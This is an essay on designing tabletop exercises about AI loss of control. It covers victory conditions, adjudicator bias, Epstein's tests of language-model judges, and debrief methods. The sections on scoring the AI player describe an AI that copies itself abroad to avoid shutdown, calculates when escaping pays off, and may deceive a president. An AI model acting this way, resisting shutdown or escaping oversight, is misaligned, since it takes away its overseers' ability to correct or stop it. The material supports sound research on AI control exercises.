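Suppose a lab scores 10 points for building superintelligence first, 4 for joining a shared pause and 0 for a catastrophe, and racing can end only in victory or catastrophe. If racing has a 40 per cent chance of victory, it is worth 4 points on average, the same as the pause. A player who thinks the chance is higher should race. If a catastrophe costs 20 points instead, racing is worth 4 points only when the chance of victory is 80 per cent. (These points and the other scores below are invented.)

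The threshold is the gap between the pause and catastrophe, divided by the gap between victory and catastrophe:

| Victory | Shared pause | Catastrophe | The lab should race if it puts victory above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 80 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | −20 | 80 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | −50 | 90 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | −110 | 95 per cent |

Even a huge penalty won't deter a player who feels certain of winning. So a President who wants the lab to stop may have more success weakening its confidence, perhaps by showing it a failed safety test, than threatening it.

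The pause is also worth less if the lab doesn't trust its rival. Suppose the lab gets nothing when the rival breaks the pause, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that. The pause is then worth only 2 points on average, and the threshold in the first row falls to 20 per cent. If inspections convinced the lab that the pause was 90 per cent likely to hold, the threshold would rise to 36 per cent.

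Deducting 20 points from every team after a catastrophe also leaves their ranking unchanged, so a player who only wants to beat the others has no reason to avoid one. The organiser should announce that nobody wins if a catastrophe happens, whatever the scores.

### Victory and shared defeat in existing games

The players' slides for *Intelligence Rising* include two ways to win. A team wins if one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) stays 3 higher than the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, either AGI or comprehensive AI services (specialised systems that can together do roughly what AGI could). Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if anyone develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures.

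The first route lets a team win without building dangerous AI, and the full-turn requirement gives its rivals a chance to respond. But a designer who borrows these rules needs to decide whether one team's victory ends the game. If it does, and a team is about to lose, its best move would be to deploy an untested AGI, even with only a 10 per cent chance that the system is safe, because losing along with everyone else is no worse for it than losing to a rival.

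Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races in their games often split the players into national blocs, and that the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Real governments might do the same, but players would also have a reason to do it if the rules treated a rival's success as their own defeat. The pattern is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the players thought they would win or lose.

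The stability track gives the teams something to protect together. Suppose stability starts at 7, and each of four teams can release one product per turn that strengthens the team but lowers stability by 1. If all four release a product every turn, stability runs out in turn 2. It lasts until turn 3 if one team holds back, turn 4 if two do and turn 7 if three do. A cautious team acting alone delays the collapse by only one turn, so it has to persuade the others.

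Players who can see a country's exact stability score may push it down to 1 and then stop, which no real government could do so precisely. *REAIM War Game*, a game about military AI that de Nooijer and Stolk designed for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, instead shows stability on a colour-coded track from green to red. If nothing in a turn affects stability, it moves halfway back to equilibrium. On a ten-point scale with an equilibrium of 7, a country at 3 would recover to 5 after one quiet turn and 6 after two.

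Letting players recover from damage gives them a good reason to pause, but it also makes it safer to come close to collapse. Some damage in a loss-of-control exercise should therefore be permanent. For example, a quiet turn might calm the public, but it wouldn't bring back a copy of the model that had escaped.

Each faction in the Dutch game also has its own secret objective. Progress towards it can bring in more funds in later turns, so players get a reward they can use during the game instead of points that matter only at the end. This works well for a company, whose success largely consists of making money. One drawback is that early success makes later success easier. Another is that extra funds are worthless after the last turn.

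In the volunteer version of *Intelligence Rising*, each team has secret goals, resources and weaknesses. Keeping goals secret makes it harder for rivals to block them just to stay ahead, because they first have to work out what the team wants from what it asks for in negotiations. Rivals can also gain leverage by discovering a team's secret weakness. For instance, the President's party might abandon the President if hospitals close, and a lab that discovered this would have a much stronger position in talks about a shutdown.

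### Conditions for each faction, or none

After the Berkeley test of *The Endgame*, the game designer who had played it considered two options for a new version. The first was to give each faction very specific victory conditions, probably public, and have everyone else lose if the AI achieved its own. Players would then have to hold back the AI while looking for chances to sabotage one another. The second was to have no victory conditions and see what happened. The designer thought this felt more scientific but was dissatisfied with it, because players need some way to win for the game to be satisfying.

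Specific conditions give every team something to do, but players may pursue the wording of a condition instead of its purpose. Under the slides' rules, two allied teams could win without making any decision about AI by moving money back and forth until one of them had a budget lead of 3, if the facilitator allowed it. *Briefing for megagames, what to include and why* (2016), written by a designer of wargames for dozens of players, leaves out victory points partly for this reason. Players look for loopholes that earn points and do things that make no sense in the story, which spoils the game for others. The designer considers a sound points system hard to write for six players and far harder for 50.

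This also happens in professional training. Frank (2012), in *Gaming the Game*, studied cadets playing a wargame to learn ground tactics. Some tried to win in ways that didn't serve the lesson, an attitude Frank calls "gamer mode". Gamer mode came and went in every session Frank analyzed, and the cadets didn't understand the game the way their instructors expected.

Alme and Hvidsten (2022) argue in *To Learn or not to Learn* that the supposed obstacles to learning in educational wargames are not a problem during play, and are even desirable, because players need to be fully absorbed. The players must then switch to reflection in the debrief. This is a reasonable defence of points in a teaching exercise, where a player who exploits a loophole while running a lab can learn from explaining why. It doesn't help much in an exploratory exercise or a comparison of policies, where the organiser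 wants to know what the lab would do, because a debrief can't recover the decision the player would have made without the loophole.

Leaving out victory conditions avoids loopholes, but players without a clear aim can become passive or theatrical. "The Public" in *The Endgame* was passive for two rounds and theatrical in the third. The United States and China also went to war early in that test. Such a war is hard to interpret because the players may have had a strategic reason for it or may just have wanted something to happen.

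### Written goals that players judge themselves

A designer can avoid most of these problems by giving each role a few written goals, so that every player has a reason to act, and asking players at the end how well they met those goals. Avin and colleagues tell players to try to bring about a world that fits their role's goals while respecting real-world constraints. The players assess the results in the debrief, without adding up points.

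The megagame designer recommends giving each team at least three objectives, all of them realistic and at least one easy to achieve. Having several goals also creates dilemmas. These could be the goals for three roles in the shutdown exercise:

| Lab's chief executive | President | Rival government's leader |
|---|---|---|
| The company can pay its staff next year | Hospitals keep treating patients | Your country gains access to the model |
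| Hospitals still trust the company | The public still supports you | Nobody can prove that you stole anything |
| The courts don't take control of the lab | No rival has a copy of the model | No copy is loose in your own networks |
| You can defend everything you told the President | You acted within the law | You have a say in any new rules on AI |

Players need to know how many goals are enough to win. League of Gamemakers' *Rethinking Winning in Games* describes a prototype in which players need three out of four victory points, and any number of them can win. If each goal has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, a player who needs all four will succeed only 13 per cent of the time, and may lose interest after the first failure. Needing only three raises the chance of winning to 48 per cent.

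A player who needs to meet only three of four goals can deliberately abandon one. This is acceptable if the President gives up some public support, but not if a player abandons the goal of preventing a loss of control. Avoiding a catastrophe should therefore be a separate condition for every player, and meeting personal goals should never make up for failing it.

Players may also judge themselves too kindly. A chief executive whose company has lost every hospital contract could still say that hospitals basically trust it. Before the first turn, each player should write down what would count as failure for each goal. In the debrief, players judge their own results first, and then someone from another team can challenge each verdict. With 12 players and one minute each, this takes 12 of the 50 minutes available.

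Goals that depend only on the final turn encourage reckless last moves. A President who no longer has to face the voters can seize a lab, and a lab can release a model whose faults will appear a month later. To discourage this, the organiser can roll a die after turn 4 of the five-turn exercise and end play on a 1, 2 or 3. A player who makes a reckless move in turn 4 then has a 50 per cent chance of having to face the consequences in turn 5. The organiser can also ask players to judge whether their goals would be met six months after play ends. The volunteer version of *Intelligence Rising* ends with scenarios that show the outcomes of players' actions, which would be a good basis for that judgement.

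The organiser may still need numbers, especially to compare policies. These could include how many turns passed between the first warning and the President hearing of it, or how many weeks hospitals went without the model. It is better not to show players these measures during the game, because a head of security who knows the organiser is timing the warning will call the President about every false alarm.

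### Keeping players from being too bold

Even players with sensible goals may take risks that a real leader would not, because nobody dies when they order a missile strike in a game.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares two Cold War games that RAND researchers created in the 1950s. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game, which was highly simplified. In one session the American and Soviet sides dropped hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and the third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. Players never used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game, which was much more realistic. W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility". People who had demanded bold policies in their publications or classrooms were usually as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

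The article attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and made them feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the games also had different rules and different kinds of players. Social scientists might have been more careful in the mathematicians' game too. Still, a designer can easily make consequences harder to ignore. For example, after any order that could kill people, the player acting as President could have to stand and explain it to the whole room for one minute, as if to the families of the people affected.

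Too much caution would also be unrealistic, and organisers are unlikely to learn much from an exercise in which nobody does anything surprising. Avin and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be a long shot with a 10 per cent chance of success. This allows some bold actions while making clear that most should be ordinary.

The rule can also help the organiser spot a team that has stopped being realistic. Each order form could include the question "How likely is it that the real person would do this?" In the five-turn exercise each team takes ten actions. If each action had a one-in-ten chance of being a long shot, a team would take four or more long shots in only about 1 per cent of sessions. A team that takes that many is probably playing for excitement, and the facilitator should speak to it privately. A team that takes none is no cause for concern, since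 that would happen in about 35 per cent of sessions.

The people who make these estimates also chose the actions, so they may find them more reasonable than anyone else would. If someone in the room has worked for a real president or chief executive, the organiser can ask that person for a second estimate of the boldest orders.

### What to reward the AI player for

If the AI player wins by taking over the world, they will try to do so whatever goals they have drawn. The designer should instead judge the AI player, like any other player, by how well they achieve their goals.

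The scores also affect when the AI acts. In the shutdown exercise, the AI's goals are to serve hospitals well and to keep at least one copy running. Suppose its player scores 10 for achieving both, 6 for a surviving copy alone and 0 if people switch everything off. The player could send a copy abroad now. That copy would certainly survive, but the hospitals would find out and stop using the model, so the player would score 6. Waiting would score 10 if the humans leave the model running and 0 if they shut it down, so the player should wait unless they think a shutdown is more than 40 per cent likely.

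Under this score, the humans' behaviour affects whether and when the AI tries to escape. A President who talks openly about a shutdown for two turns before ordering one may give the AI a reason to escape and time to do it. If the AI's player scored 10 just for escaping, they would try in the first turn whatever the President said, and the humans would learn nothing about timing.

A public rule that everyone else loses if the AI wins also reveals too much, because players learn from it that the AI is their enemy. A neutral version would be "The human teams fail if, at the end, nobody can correct or switch off an AI system whose actions matter." This doesn't reveal the AI's goals, and a well-behaved AI can help the human teams avoid failure.

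The neutral rule counts a benevolent AI that nobody can switch off as a failure, because the exercise is about control and the humans might have had no way to stop the AI if its goals had been worse. Some players will object, particularly if the hospitals are running better than before. The organiser can report the AI's goals alongside the loss of control so readers can decide how bad the ending was.

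The person playing the AI also needs to know that playing well means acting in ways that fit the AI's goals. A player with a sound AI may follow every order and spend the day summarising reports, while one with a power-seeking AI may deceive a president. The control cell can check players' actions against the reasons they wrote for each aim. Before play starts, the organiser should tell players that nobody will judge them by how much trouble they cause.

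## Limiting the influence of designers and adjudicators

The control cell checks whether the AI player's actions fit the AI's goals, but often nobody checks the control cell. Downes-Martin considers this a basic error. Organisers assume adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are the dominant players. As Epstein summarises the argument, whoever decides what each move achieves controls the reality everyone else sees.

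In the five-hour shutdown exercise, the President's team gives ten orders, while the facilitator rules on 40 actions. The President has a written brief, but the facilitator does not. Other players can question the President's performance afterwards, but nobody in the game can refuse the facilitator's decisions.

The argument is strongest for exploratory exercises, where nobody can check a ruling against experience. Its strength also depends on how much the rulings decide. RAND's format has no rulings, so the people who write its scenario have the most influence instead.

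Downes-Martin proposes analysing the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players'. Before play, a facilitator can write down how they expect the session to end and seal the prediction in an envelope. If the session ends that way, somebody should look closely at the rulings that led to that ending, although the facilitator may simply have been right.

### Influence before and during play

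CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a study of how professional military wargames fail, divides a game into ten elements, including the scenario, the models behind it, the rules, the participants and the analysis. Organisers settle most of these before the players arrive, so even fair rulings can't make an exercise neutral.

A single line in the players' brief can affect the outcome more than any adjudicator's ruling. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute in which AI players twice avoided war when they set their own agendas. In a third game, the designers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations, but those games specified the players' goals and gave them a menu of moves. League and Dawson ran each version only a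 few times and say they don't know which difference mattered.

These invented examples show how an organiser could tilt the shutdown exercise, perhaps without meaning to:

| When | Influence | Example | How someone could spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | Scenario | The first report calls the model "rogue" before anyone has investigated | Read the briefing |
| Before play | Odds | The designer's table gives every shutdown a 20 per cent chance of success | Ask a sceptic to fill in the same table |
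| Before play | Menu of actions | The President's card lists five ways to use force and one way to negotiate | Compare the card with what testers try when they have no card |
| During play | Rulings | The facilitator accepts vague plans from the AI player but demands details from the lab | Compare the written reasons for both sides' rulings |
| During play | Hints | The facilitator looks relieved when the President mentions data centres abroad | Have an observer note how the facilitator reacts to players |
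| During play | Pacing | The facilitator ends a turn just as two governments are about to agree | Record when each phase starts and stops |

Designers who shape an exercise before play usually leave a document that outsiders can read, but a facilitator's hint during play leaves no record unless somebody writes it down. Facilitators can also change the story unintentionally by missing things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to follow the state of the world in online games, where players held many video chats at once and sent each other private messages.

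In the US Army War College's student wargame, according to War Room, instructors deliberately adjusted outcomes so that students had to deal with particular problems, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is reasonable in a course, but in an exploratory exercise the adjusted outcome could be reported as a consequence of the players' decisions. The facilitator should therefore mark any result they changed for teaching purposes.

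### Epstein's test of four ways to rule

In October 2026, Epstein published an experiment that measures how much rulings depend on the adjudicator. It consists of nine games of an exercise about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. Each game has seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and the regulator, and lasts six one-month turns. A fixed script chose all 42 actions in each game.

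Epstein kept every die roll the same and had the actions adjudicated in four ways: by a rulebook alone, by a language model adjusting the rulebook's result, by a language model ruling freely, and by the median estimate from a panel of four language models. The single judges were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 joined them on the panel.

In one case, a player gave an action a 60 per cent chance of success, and the 20-sided die showed 10. The rulebook converted 60 per cent to a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded with 12. Gemini, adjudicating without fixed rules, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

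Under the rulebook, any roll of 7 or more would succeed, which amounted to a 70 per cent chance. Gemini had estimated the chance at 45 per cent. The outcome would have been the same on most rolls, but a roll from 7 to 11 succeeds under the rulebook and fails under Gemini's estimate.

Epstein counted how often this happened across all 378 actions. Some of the changes were due only to inconsistent judging, so Epstein also had the single judges rule on the same actions again.

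| What changed | Share of outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same model adjusted the rulebook again | Opus 2.9%, Gemini 6.1% |
| Nothing: the same model ruled freely again | Opus 15.9%, Gemini 13.5% |
| Gemini replaced Opus, both adjusting the rulebook | 7.9% |
| Gemini replaced Opus, both ruling freely | 17.5% |
| The panel replaced the rulebook | 10.6% |

If two judges each rule inconsistently, they will sometimes disagree even if they have the same views. After allowing for this, replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 per cent of outcomes, and nine games are too few to confirm even that small effect. How much freedom the judge had mattered more than which model was judging.

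Giving the judge a starting number seems to help even when the judge usually changes it. When adjusting the rulebook, Gemini kept the original target in 93 per cent of rulings and Opus in 16 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent when it ruled again.

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, or about one action in nine. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked for bias by counting successes would have missed most of these changes.

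These changes can affect an exercise's conclusions. In the published games, a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six out of nine. Only 15 rulings determined this result. Under the panel's rulings, it would have happened in all nine. Every judge Epstein reran gave a different count from its first attempt. Another finding, that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first attempt, and only one repeat lowered the count, to eight.

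Epstein suggests that organisers count how many rulings each conclusion rests on, which they can do from the logs alone. Suppose an exercise has two sessions, and the shutdown fails in each because of a single ruling that gave failure a 60 per cent chance. Both shutdowns would fail 36 per cent of the time at those odds, but only 9 per cent of the time if another adjudicator had set the chance at 30 per cent. A finding that shutdowns failed in every session could therefore easily reflect one adjudicator's odds rather than anything about governments.

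The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers. No human adjudicators ruled on the same actions, so we don't know whether human facilitators would be more consistent than the models. The models also had less information than a human umpire would. They saw the briefing, the action, the players' resources and their own earlier rulings, but not the full state of the game.

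No players reacted to the new rulings either, so Epstein could attribute each change to the adjudicator. In a real session, a reversed ruling in the first turn could change everything that follows, or players might adapt and reach the same ending. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, which made the exercise and sells similar ones, so a test by someone else would be valuable.

If human facilitators were as inconsistent as these models, a facilitator who ruled on the same shutdown exercise twice without written starting odds would change about six of the 40 outcomes. With written starting odds, one or two would change. This estimate is rough, but it is a good reason to write the odds down.

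### Safeguards and their costs

Fixing the odds before play stops an adjudicator from choosing numbers to reach a preferred ending. The designer of the shutdown exercise might predict 15 of the 40 actions, such as cutting the network or inspecting the lab. Writing the odds for these takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. For an unexpected action, the facilitator can start from the odds for the most similar action in the table and explain in writing any change of more than 20 percentage points. However, a table can be consistent and still reflect the designer's mistaken beliefs, for example by making every shutdown fail.

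**Logging the reason for each ruling** helps an adjudicator keep the game world consistent. CNA uses the term "hand wave" for events that break a game's own rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. For example, a facilitator might rule in turn 2 that the lab's engineers can manage without the model, and in turn 4 that they can't. Writing one sentence with the reason and the main assumption takes perhaps 30 seconds, or 20 minutes over 40 rulings. That is nearly half a turn, so an assistant should write while the facilitator talks. In a handbook that Epstein cites, the British defence ministry also asks adjudicators how confident they are in each result, which adds only a word to each entry.

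Panels limit the effect of one person's unusual views. Removing one member of Epstein's panel changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, and no member had much more influence than the others. A three-person panel for the shutdown exercise would need two more experts for the day. It is better to use the panel only for the few rulings that could decide the ending, because discussing all 40 rulings for an extra two minutes each would add 80 minutes. The three members may still make the same mistake if they have read the same forecasts.

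**Rotating adjudicators** can expose such a mistake if the new person is willing to disagree. The three main facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* ran 20, 19 and 15 of its 43 games, sharing some. But they regularly exchanged lessons, and facilitators recruited their successors through professional networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this limited diversity.

Rotating adjudicators makes sessions harder to compare, because a difference in results may come from the change of adjudicator. If an organiser is testing two policies over four sessions, each of two adjudicators should run one session of each policy. Changing adjudicators during a session is riskier, since the replacement has to learn all the hidden facts in a few minutes.

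An outside reviewer can rule again on a sample of actions without seeing the original rulings. Applying the original die rolls to the new rulings shows how many outcomes would change. Twenty rulings at three minutes each take an hour, plus time to read the scenario. Epstein plans a larger check in which two wargamers will rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' answers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a researcher who hadn't facilitated any of the games ask the three facilitators to list their lessons separately before comparing them. This takes little effort and stops one person's account from shaping the others' at that stage, though it can't undo the influence of years of earlier conversations.

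**Checking that every ending is reachable** helps keep designers from pushing players into a decision and then reporting that the players chose it. Epstein proposes showing before play that another path exists. That path should also have a reasonable chance of success. Suppose the humans can keep control only by finding the AI's copy, winning a rival's help, cutting the power and keeping the hospitals open. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, they will succeed 6 per cent of the time; at 80 per cent each, they will succeed 41 per cent of the time. Designers can calculate this in minutes from a table of odds. In a free-form game, testers have to try to reach each ending, which can take a full session.

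**Playtesting with sceptics** can reveal assumptions that the whole design team shares. Regular players may not be sceptical enough. In at least 25 of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games, more than half the participants worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Their knowledge made the games more realistic, but an organiser also needs somebody who thinks loss of control is unlikely, and ideally somebody who thinks it is almost certain.

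The testers should fill in the odds table before they see the designer's numbers. If one tester gives a shutdown a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 10, running the game with both numbers would be more informative than treating 50 as neutral, because neither tester believes 50. Testing mainly requires half a day from each tester and the work of fixing whatever they find.

An organiser who can use only two of these safeguards should probably set the most important odds in advance and log the reasons for every ruling. Neither requires another expert, and an outsider can use the log to review the game later.

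### Varying the scenario at random

A designer who isn't sure whether an assumption matters can vary it at random and compare the results. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine*, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams, and each team advised the US President on using a new AI-enabled weapon.

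Each team was randomly told whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew had a lot of training or a little. In the second move, the President used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and a misfire caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. Teams then learned, again at random, that China wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, so the exercise had eight versions.

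China's attitude affected the teams' responses. Crew training had no detectable effect. The weapon's accuracy seemed to make some difference, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

Because the second move was the same for everyone, no adjudicator could bias it. But teams that had advised against using the weapon still had to deal with the misfire, so the game couldn't show whether their advice would have prevented a crisis.

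Random variation also takes a lot of people. With 21 teams and eight versions, there are fewer than three teams per version, so it makes sense to compare about ten teams with the other 11 on one assumption at a time. Suppose 8 of 11 teams chose to retaliate when China was escalating, and 3 of 10 did when it wasn't. If China's attitude made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 9 per cent of the time. (These results are invented.)

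Most organisers of loss-of-control exercises will have far fewer than 21 teams, so they should vary only one assumption, preferably a disputed one that is easy to change. In the two-hour shutdown exercise, half the groups could read that the model "has escaped" and the other half that it "may have copied itself". If the two halves made different recommendations, that would be a reason to run more sessions, but it wouldn't prove that the wording caused the difference.

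### Language models as aids to adjudication

The Army War College used a language model to make free adjudication practical for instructors. After students presented their plans, the instructors discussed the main results and gave the model the plans, course material and scenario book. The model looked for points where the two sides' plans clashed, recommended an outcome and produced a detailed timeline. In large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated the losses.

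War Room reports that the participating instructors considered the game a success, but the process gave the model some influence they hadn't planned. In the first version, the instructors didn't tell the model how to judge the plans. It chose to compare risk with decisiveness, and to consider how well each plan combined different kinds of forces and worked with allies. These criteria happened to resemble the curriculum. In a loss-of-control exercise, a model might decide that speed matters more than legality, and every ruling would then favour a President who ignored the courts. The organiser should therefore write the criteria before the exercise.

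Detailed output can also make a guess look like a measurement. One of the War College's reports put the losses of two Chinese amphibious brigades at about 70 per cent. The model behind that figure used a list of forces, but nobody has comparable data on how many copies of an AI would survive a shutdown. If the facilitator decides that "some" copies survive, the report shouldn't give a figure such as "37 per cent".

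The model sometimes invented facts, so the instructors had to edit its reports. Epstein's results suggest that human review is also useful because the models didn't flag difficult cases. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Running the same model repeatedly doesn't reveal its biases. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where weighing it a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. They recommend comparing different models and checking their results against something independent of the models. In a small exercise, the facilitator could write down the odds of an outcome before asking two models from different developers for theirs. If either model's estimate differs from the facilitator's by more than 20 percentage points, the facilitator should read that model's reasons before rolling the dice.

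A model may also repeat a familiar story instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, an AI-controlled France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model ruling on an escaped AI might follow the plot of a well-known forecast. The organiser can test for this by changing an important fact, such as whether the AI has internet access, and seeing whether the ruling changes.

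Language models aren't a good replacement for sceptical playtesters unless the organiser has tested them. When Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate players, even describing the players with terms such as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the results. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may play such roles better. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that a model told to be sceptical will find what a real sceptic would.

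A model that plays the AI system shouldn't also rule on that system's actions. Epstein cites research in which language models favoured their own text. Even if the rulings were fair, human players would have good reason to distrust the result.

Confidentiality can limit the choice of model. The War College began with a government system that kept freezing and losing information, so its teams moved to commercial services, often through instructors' own subscriptions. The material was unclassified, but the instructors worried that it could reveal how American officers think. A model on the organiser's own computers avoids this risk and won't change between sessions, although it may be less capable.

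In most loss-of-control exercises, a language model is more useful as an assistant than as a judge. It can draft news reports, search the log for contradictions and suggest reasons the facilitator has missed. Mistakes in these tasks are easier to catch than a mistaken ruling that players have already acted on.

### Correcting the record in the debrief

The debrief is the players' best chance to challenge the facilitator. Avin and colleagues also let players dispute how others chose their actions. A lab executive might accept the odds of a cyberattack, for example, but think that no real President would have ordered it.

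The five-hour shutdown exercise could use its 50-minute debrief like this:

1. **Objections, 5 minutes.** Each player privately writes down any rulings they think were wrong, and why.
2. **Hidden facts, 10 minutes.** The ledger keeper reveals the AI's goals, the location of its copies and any secret deals. The control cell reads out the AI player's reasons.
3. **Goals, 12 minutes.** Players judge how well they met their goals, and others can disagree.
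4. **Disputed rulings, 15 minutes.** Players withdraw any objections that the hidden facts have answered, and the group discusses the most important of the rest.
5. **Conclusions, 8 minutes.** Each player writes down one result they believe and one they think came from the way the organisers ran the game.

Players should write down their objections to rulings before they learn the hidden facts, because a strange ruling may seem obvious afterwards. Asking them again once they know the facts also shows which objections came from missing information. For example, if players objected to a failed shutdown, they will drop the objection when they learn that it failed because of a secret copy of the AI. If they still object, they may have found a mistake in the odds.

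Suppose the facilitator gave the lab a 40 per cent chance of cutting off the model, and the lab's player rolled 46 on percentile dice and failed. In the debrief, everyone privately writes down the odds they would have given, and the median is 55 per cent. At those odds, the same roll would have succeeded. The group can't know how the rest of the game would have gone, so the report shouldn't include an invented alternative history. It should include the fact that players disputed the ruling and a list of the conclusions that depend on it.

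The facilitator shouldn't chair this part of the debrief, because people may be reluctant to criticise someone they have worked with all day. The outside reviewer or ledger keeper could do it instead. Players who lost have a reason to blame the rulings, so the chair should ask the winners the same questions.

Experienced wargamers have a rule of thumb that players will accept a defeat if they understand why they lost. Epstein could not trace it to a published source and has not tested it. Even if it is true, players may accept a ruling only because the explanation was convincing. The record should therefore include the original odds, the reason, the objection and the group's revised estimate, even when everyone leaves satisfied.

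### A one-page disclosure form

A Military Operations Research Society working group, cited by Epstein, warns of games that look sound but mislead the people who have to act on them. Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes AI-judged results should state how the judge worked, how often it contradicted itself and how many rulings support each conclusion. The form below adapts this idea for human-run exercises and adds the choices organisers make before play. The game and all the answers are invented.

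| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was the exercise for? | To explore how a government order to shut down an AI model could fail |
| Who took part? | Two sessions of five hours, each with 12 human roles and one AI player. Most players worked on AI policy |
| Who paid for it, designed it and ruled on actions? | An AI safety charity paid. One person designed the game and adjudicated session 1. A second person adjudicated session 2 |
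| What did the organisers decide before play? | Hospitals relied on the model, its abilities didn't grow, and it would secretly resist a shutdown in both sessions |
| What could players do? | Each team could propose any two actions per turn |
| Who set the odds? | Of 80 rulings, 30 used odds written before play, 44 used an adjudicator's judgement and 6 used a vote |
| Did adjudicators record their reasons? | For 71 of the 80 rulings |
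| Could the game have ended differently? | Testers reached three of the four planned endings. Nobody reached the one in which the rival government returned its copy |
| Did sceptics test it? | One did, and thought the odds of escape were too high. The designer lowered them from 60 to 45 per cent |
| Did staff steer play? | The facilitator gave one hint in session 1 and extended a turn by five minutes in session 2. Nobody changed a result for teaching purposes |
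| Did staff use a language model? | It drafted news reports, which a person checked. It made no rulings. The organisers can supply its name, version and instructions |
| Did anyone repeat the rulings? | An outside reviewer ruled again on 20 of the 44 judgement calls without seeing the originals. On the same dice rolls, 4 outcomes changed |
| What did players dispute? | Nine rulings. Hidden facts explained five. The group's own odds would have reversed two of the other four |
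| What does each conclusion rest on? | "The lab delayed warning the government" rests on players' decisions in both sessions. "The shutdown failed" rests on two rulings, one of them disputed |
| What can't the results show? | How likely a real shutdown is to fail, or how officials would treat a model that didn't resist |
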